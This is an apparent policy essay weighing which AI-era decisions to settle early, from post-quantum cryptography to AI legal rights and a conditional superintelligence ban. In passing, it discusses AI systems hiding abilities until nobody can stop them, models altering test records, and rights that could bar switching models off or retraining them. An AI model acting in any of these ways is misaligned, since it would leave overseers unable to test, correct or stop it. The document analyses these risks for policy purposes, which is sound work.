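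People can easily judge their own proposals too generously. Almost everyone with a plan says that time is running out, so it helps to ask which event will make it too late to act, and whether a later government really couldn't act after it. If a plan takes a long time to carry out, that is a reason to start work early, but seldom a reason to fix the result. A law is reversible only if the people who could repeal it are likely to do so. For example, the American rule about old emails has survived for 40 years although hardly anyone defends it.

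### When the tests disagree

Conflicts often arise because a proposal combines decisions that people could make separately. A treaty dividing up the stars would settle both how to stop anyone from grabbing them first, which is urgent, and who should get them, which could wait for centuries. If the chance to decide is running out but nobody knows the right answer, the best early measure is usually a temporary one that lets people decide later.

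Reversibility also undermines agreements between rivals. If the United States and China promised to share the gains from superintelligence but either could withdraw at a month's notice, the promise would not protect whichever country fell behind. They could instead require both countries' consent to any change. They could then correct a mistake that hurt both, but a mistake that favoured one side would probably last, because that side would refuse to correct it.

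Some conflicts remain even after such repairs. The choice between acting and waiting then depends on which option's worst result would be easier to fix. If neither could be fixed, it depends on how likely each result is, so people who estimate those odds differently will also disagree about the rule.

### A threat that people could define in advance

Ball told 80,000 Hours that a democratic government should mostly react to events, but he made an exception for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that let strangers communicate securely over the internet. Ball called the threat "basically mathematical certainty". He overstated its reach when he said it covered all existing cryptography, since ciphers that rely on a shared secret key are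 much less exposed. Still, engineers knew what an attacker could do with such a computer decades before anyone could build one.

The move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers needed an early start. The US standards agency, NIST, took ten years to choose and test replacements for today's encryption, according to *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). In this June 2026 memorandum, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told federal agencies to protect key exchange in their most sensitive systems by 2030, digital signatures in those systems by 2031, and everything else by 2035. He wrote that nobody was known to have a quantum computer able to break today's encryption, but that one might arrive in the coming decade.

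A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why that isn't too early. It adds the number of years a message must stay secret to the number of years it will take to replace the encryption. If the total is longer than the time until the quantum computer arrives, somebody will be able to read messages that should still be secret. For example, an agency might replace its last old system in 2035, having just used it to send a message that must stay secret for ten years. That message is safe only if no such computer exists before 2045. Spies can collect messages before the computer exists, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later.

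Even this early decision rested partly on an assumption that now looks weaker. The main new standards rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November 2026, little more than two years after NIST published those standards, Anthropic released a theoretical quantum attack that exploits the extra structure in the standards' lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers, the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks on the standards, which were already far out of reach. But the attack means that larger versions of these schemes would add much less security than experts had believed.

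The cryptographers recommended continuing the move away from the old systems, because a quantum computer could break those far more easily. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported similar advice from experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NSA left the lattice standards unchanged and urged the operators of classified and military networks to switch faster.

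The early decision to replace the old encryption held up because it did not depend on a single algorithm. The engineers had kept that decision separate from the choice of replacement, which was less robust. Vought requires agencies to make their systems "cryptographically agile", for example by keeping the choice of algorithm in a settings file that an administrator can change without new software. NIST had also approved a slower signature scheme that doesn't use lattices.

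Ball thinks biosecurity and cybersecurity are the parts of AI policy most like this, though with more possibilities to cover. Both seem to fit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests stockpiling protective equipment, installing germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors and tracking new pathogens, all of which would also help against a natural pandemic. Protecting AI models from theft fits too, because security engineers already know roughly how spies break in and how long better defences take to build.

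The comparison with cryptography fits loss of control over a superintelligence much less well. Cryptographers can test a new scheme against an attacker whose powers they have specified, but nobody can specify what a superintelligence might try, so nobody can say when a defence against it is finished.

### Limits on seizing power, reports and tests

MacAskill and Moorhouse want institutions in place now to stop any person or group from using AI to seize control of a country. The case for acting early is unusually strong here, because people will find it harder to agree on limits as they learn who stands to gain. For now, AI researchers could also refuse to work for any company that crossed certain lines, but that threat will mean little once AI does their jobs.

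Ball gave the best reason to wait. In 2025 he thought the American military would need 15 to 20 years, perhaps more, to connect its equipment to a common system, and he worried more that it would adopt AI too slowly. Limits written long before such systems exist might block useful defences and miss the real danger. But someone planning a coup might need only a few loyal automated units in the capital, and those could arrive much sooner.

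A legislature can avoid most of the technical guesses by deciding who may give orders to military AI systems and who may countermand them, and by barring any one official from doing both. Those rules make sense whether the systems fly, drive or only plan. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also proposes spreading data centres and chip production among democratic countries. This is riskier, because every extra site is another target for thieves.

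The case for deciding early is clearest for rules that require companies to give governments information. Winter and Bullock argue that an agency which starts collecting reports only once transformative AI has arrived will handle companies' secrets less safely and less efficiently than one with years of practice. When the Biden administration consulted on its reporting rule, the companies the rule would have covered did not object to the basic idea of reporting, though OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to what they would report and how often. The best argument for waiting is that a store of secrets attracts spies, so a government that can't protect the reports should not collect the most sensitive ones yet. But that is a reason to start by building a secure office, which also takes time.

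It is harder to say whether technical standards for containing or testing superintelligence should be set early. Winter and Bullock want governments to expand their testing of advanced models and to subsidise independent testers, and they note that OpenAI, Anthropic and President Trump's AI Action Plan have all supported more testing. Good standards take years to develop, as the cryptographers found. But a standard for a system nobody has built may measure the wrong thing, and a company whose model passes a bad test may take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

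Standards bodies could separate the duty from the method, as cryptographers do. A law could require every developer to pass the current tests and let a competent office replace a test as soon as models can beat it. Some containment rules also seem safe to write now, such as requiring developers to record what a model does during testing and prevent the model from altering those records. A fixed score above which a superintelligence counts as safe would be much less useful, because nobody has experience of what such a score would mean.

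### Space and a world constitution

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that nobody send missions beyond the solar system without a high degree of international consensus, at least for now. They estimate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. The fastest could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade. If a settled system is easy to defend, as they think it may be, whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely. No one on Earth could call the probes back either, because a faster one sent a few years later would barely gain on them.

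Countries would give up little by adopting a bar on such probes today, when none of them can send one. They would also lose little by keeping it for a while. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the part of the universe people could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so a 50-year bar would put about a hundred-millionth of it out of reach.

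The case for waiting is that a clumsy rule might stop harmless science. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to use a laser to send hundreds or thousands of tiny probes towards Alpha Centauri. A ban on all interstellar missions would cover these probes, but a ban limited to probes that can copy themselves or build a settlement would allow them and be closer to the actual worry.

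A treaty may be hard to get. In Universe Today's *The Outer Space Treaty was Signed in 1967*, the researcher Jacob Haqq-Misra said that new space treaties are unlikely, and that law will more likely come from industry practice, contracts, national legislation and lawsuits. He still wanted space agencies to plan for settlement "with foresight". Governments already have to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so the main space powers could write the same condition into their launch licences. This would not stop a company that built its probes in an asteroid factory and ignored its government, but it would make clear that the launch was illegal.

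A permanent division of space resources is a far larger step. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that captured most of the rest could far outgrow every other country without attacking anyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to Russia, which used a temporary military advantage to expand its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and still holds much of it. Rivals will find it easiest to agree on shares before any of them has the rockets and robots to take everything.

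Governments that divided up space now would be allocating resources whose value nobody knows, on behalf of people who don't exist yet, and they could hardly redraw the map after settlers had arrived. Less permanent rules could achieve many of the same goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest restrictions that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments could also settle whether a company owns what it mines in space. American law has allowed this since 2015, but the Outer Space Treaty is unclear about it. Rivals who want a guarantee can promise each other a minimum share without deciding which asteroids or stars it will include.

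Adopting a permanent constitution for a world government is the decision that most needs to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't propose a world government, but they think one could arise if a single country outgrew all the others combined, or if the major powers agreed to form one to manage rapid change. In either case, a hastily written constitution might last an extremely long time, with AI enforcing it and no rival state to compete with it. The best reasons to start drafting now are to avoid that haste and to write before anyone knows who would rule.

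The best reason not to settle a world constitution in advance is that one written in 1925 would probably have protected the European empires' colonies, since those empires would have helped to write it. Most of the movements that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists among the last century's political changes, such as decolonisation and the spread of universal human rights, would have had to overturn it. Scholars can still draft and criticise constitutions without anybody adopting one. The only clause that seems safe to agree on now is that no world constitution may forbid its own amendment.

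| Decision | Window closes early? | Long lead time? | Easier while winners are unknown? | Robust? | Reversible? | What to settle now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on using AI to seize power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by a legislature | Who may command AI systems and who may stop them |
| Information-gathering duties | Partly | Yes | Little difference | Yes | Yes | The duty, and a secure office to read the reports |
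| Temporary bar on settlement probes | Yes, though perhaps not soon | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | A bar on probes that can copy themselves or settle |
| Permanent division of space resources | Yes, for a fair bargain | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly | Limits on exclusive claims, and perhaps minimum shares |
| Standards for containing or testing superintelligence | Partly | Yes | Little difference | Basic methods yes, pass marks no | Yes, if an office can replace tests | Laboratories, records and a duty to pass current tests |
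| Legal rights for AI systems | Partly | Yes | No | Depends on the right | Depends on the right | Protections that transfer no power |
| Permanent world constitution | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps never | Drafts, and a right of amendment |

### Legal rights for AI systems

It is hard to decide what rights AI systems should have because nobody knows what would make one conscious, and people may still disagree about this long after AI systems are everywhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse still see a case for letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. If the systems have experiences that matter, these rights could prevent cruelty on an enormous scale. The rights might also make people safer, because a system that can pursue its aims lawfully has less reason to deceive anyone or seize power.

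An early decision to deny AI systems rights could become entrenched, because companies would build their businesses on AI workers they don't have to pay and would resist any law that gave those workers a claim. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which farmers have bred for productivity and keep in vast numbers. Denying rights could also make the evidence about whether AI systems have feelings less reliable. A company that owns its models has a motive to train them to say that they feel nothing, or that they enjoy serving, while a company that sells AI companions has a motive to train them to say that they have feelings. In either case, a court could learn very little from the model's own statements.

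Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 already passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. Either state could still repeal its law fairly easily because no large industry depends on it yet, but that may change by 2035.

Early recognition could be even harder to reverse, because the new rights-holders could defend their rights. Suppose AI systems own 1% of a country's wealth, and their holdings grow by 20% a year while everyone else's grow by 5%. They would own half of the country's wealth after about 34 years without breaking a law. Voting rights would shift power much faster. If every running copy of a model had a vote, a company that started 160 million copies on election day could outvote everyone who voted in the 2024 American presidential election. Nobody could then repeal the rule without the copies' consent.

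Recognizing AI models as legal persons might also interfere with safety. Researchers test models by deceiving them, alter their goals through training, and switch them off. Any of these might be illegal if a model had the rights of a person. A legislature that granted such rights to a dangerous system could unintentionally ban the tests needed to discover the danger.

Not knowing who will win helps less here than with a treaty, because AI companies already know they would lose money if their models had to be paid, and the models take no part in the decision. A Rawlsian test would ask which laws people would choose if they did not know whether they would turn out to be a human or an AI system. That test assumes one could turn out to be an AI system, which is the question in dispute.

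Sorting rights by how much power they would transfer to AI systems is more useful than deciding whether those systems are persons. A ban on gratuitous cruelty to them would transfer almost none. If the systems feel nothing, the ban will have wasted some money and perhaps inconvenienced a few users. Keeping old models is similar, since storage is cheap and deletion is permanent. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists. Legislators could require this of all large developers while waiting to learn more.

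MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest minimum standards for the design of digital minds. A sentient system would have to be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse a task for good reason, and say that it wanted to leave its situation. Accuracy is hard to enforce when nobody knows the truth, but a regulator could forbid companies from training a model to give a particular answer about its feelings. This rule would be useful whether or not AI systems turn out to be conscious, because it protects the evidence that people will need to find out.

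Rights to own property and make contracts are riskier. A legislature could try them on a small scale, with a cap on what a system may own and a human trustee who can freeze the account. Voting should come last, if at all, because it would be the hardest right to take back. Copying also makes it unclear what a vote would represent, since a thousand nearly identical copies may be a thousand beings or a single one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a similar puzzle about a right to be switched off. Such a right would mean little unless it also barred the owner from reloading a saved copy.

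A cautious government would avoid declaring either that AI systems can never have rights or that they already have them. But if the systems do suffer, each year of delay adds to the harm, and the number of systems is growing quickly.

### A conditional ban on superintelligence

The tests give the most mixed results for a ban that would last until developers can show that a superintelligence would be safe, which is roughly what the Future of Life Institute's statement calls for. It would be too late for a ban once somebody had built one. Inspection and treaties need years of preparation, and rivals would probably agree more easily before either was close to winning. But the ban isn't robust, because it would do great harm if the danger were small. It is reversible in law, though perhaps not in practice.

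An example with invented numbers shows how much the case for a ban depends on the forecasts. Suppose a safe superintelligence is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. A ban gives researchers time to halve the risk of catastrophe, but the delay reduces the value by 5. There is a 10% chance that the ban stays in force forever, which leaves a world worth 50. If rivals ignore the ban and build the system, the country that held back gets 80% of what it would have had without a ban.

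If the danger is 30%, going ahead is worth 70. A ban that everyone obeys is worth 77, because it gives a 90% chance of an outcome worth 80 and a 10% chance of being stuck at 50. A ban that rivals ignore is worth 56. The ban is better only if the chance that rivals obey it is above two thirds.

The required chance falls to 36% if the danger is 50%, and to 5% if the danger is 90%. If the danger is 10%, the ban is worse even if everyone obeys it. Ball and Tegmark estimate the danger very differently, so they could agree on every other number here and still reach opposite conclusions.

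Reversibility matters most to people with moderate estimates of the danger. If the chance that the ban stays forever rises from 10% to 50%, someone who puts the danger at 30% should reject the ban even if all rivals would comply, while someone who puts it at 90% should hardly change their mind. The value people place on a world without superintelligence also matters. Someone who rates ordinary human progress at 90 on this scale would rather keep the ban forever than accept a 20% danger.

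The calculation also depends on the ban making superintelligence safer. If researchers learned nothing and governments usually lifted the ban anyway, the ban would be worse than no ban at every level of danger above, because it would only postpone the same risk. So the condition for lifting the ban must be one that unsafe systems can't meet, and researchers must be free to do the work needed to meet it. Ball doubts that a ban would allow this work.

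A single probability simplifies the effect of rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with a large lead would have room to slow down, and might keep its lead by promising to share the benefits with countries behind it. They also warn that a ban on building the most advanced systems could make later progress more abrupt. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, progress could be far faster when it ended than it would have been without a ban. A government could reduce this risk by lifting the ban in stages, or by also limiting the largest stocks of chips.

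Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that an international treaty against advanced AI had no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future, in either the United States or Europe. That judgement was about politics, which a disaster could change within days, so it is a better reason to prepare the terms of a ban than to ignore the possibility of one.

People who disagree about the danger might still agree now on what evidence would bring a ban into force and what evidence would end it. Their disagreement makes such a deal easier, because a sceptic who expects the evidence never to appear gives up little by signing, while a worried person expects it to appear and bring the ban into force. It is hard to describe the evidence precisely enough, and Anthropic struggled to do so even for its own models. The evidence would also come too late if a system could hide its abilities until nobody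 was able to stop it, so anyone who thinks this likely has good reason to want the ban in force before any evidence appears.
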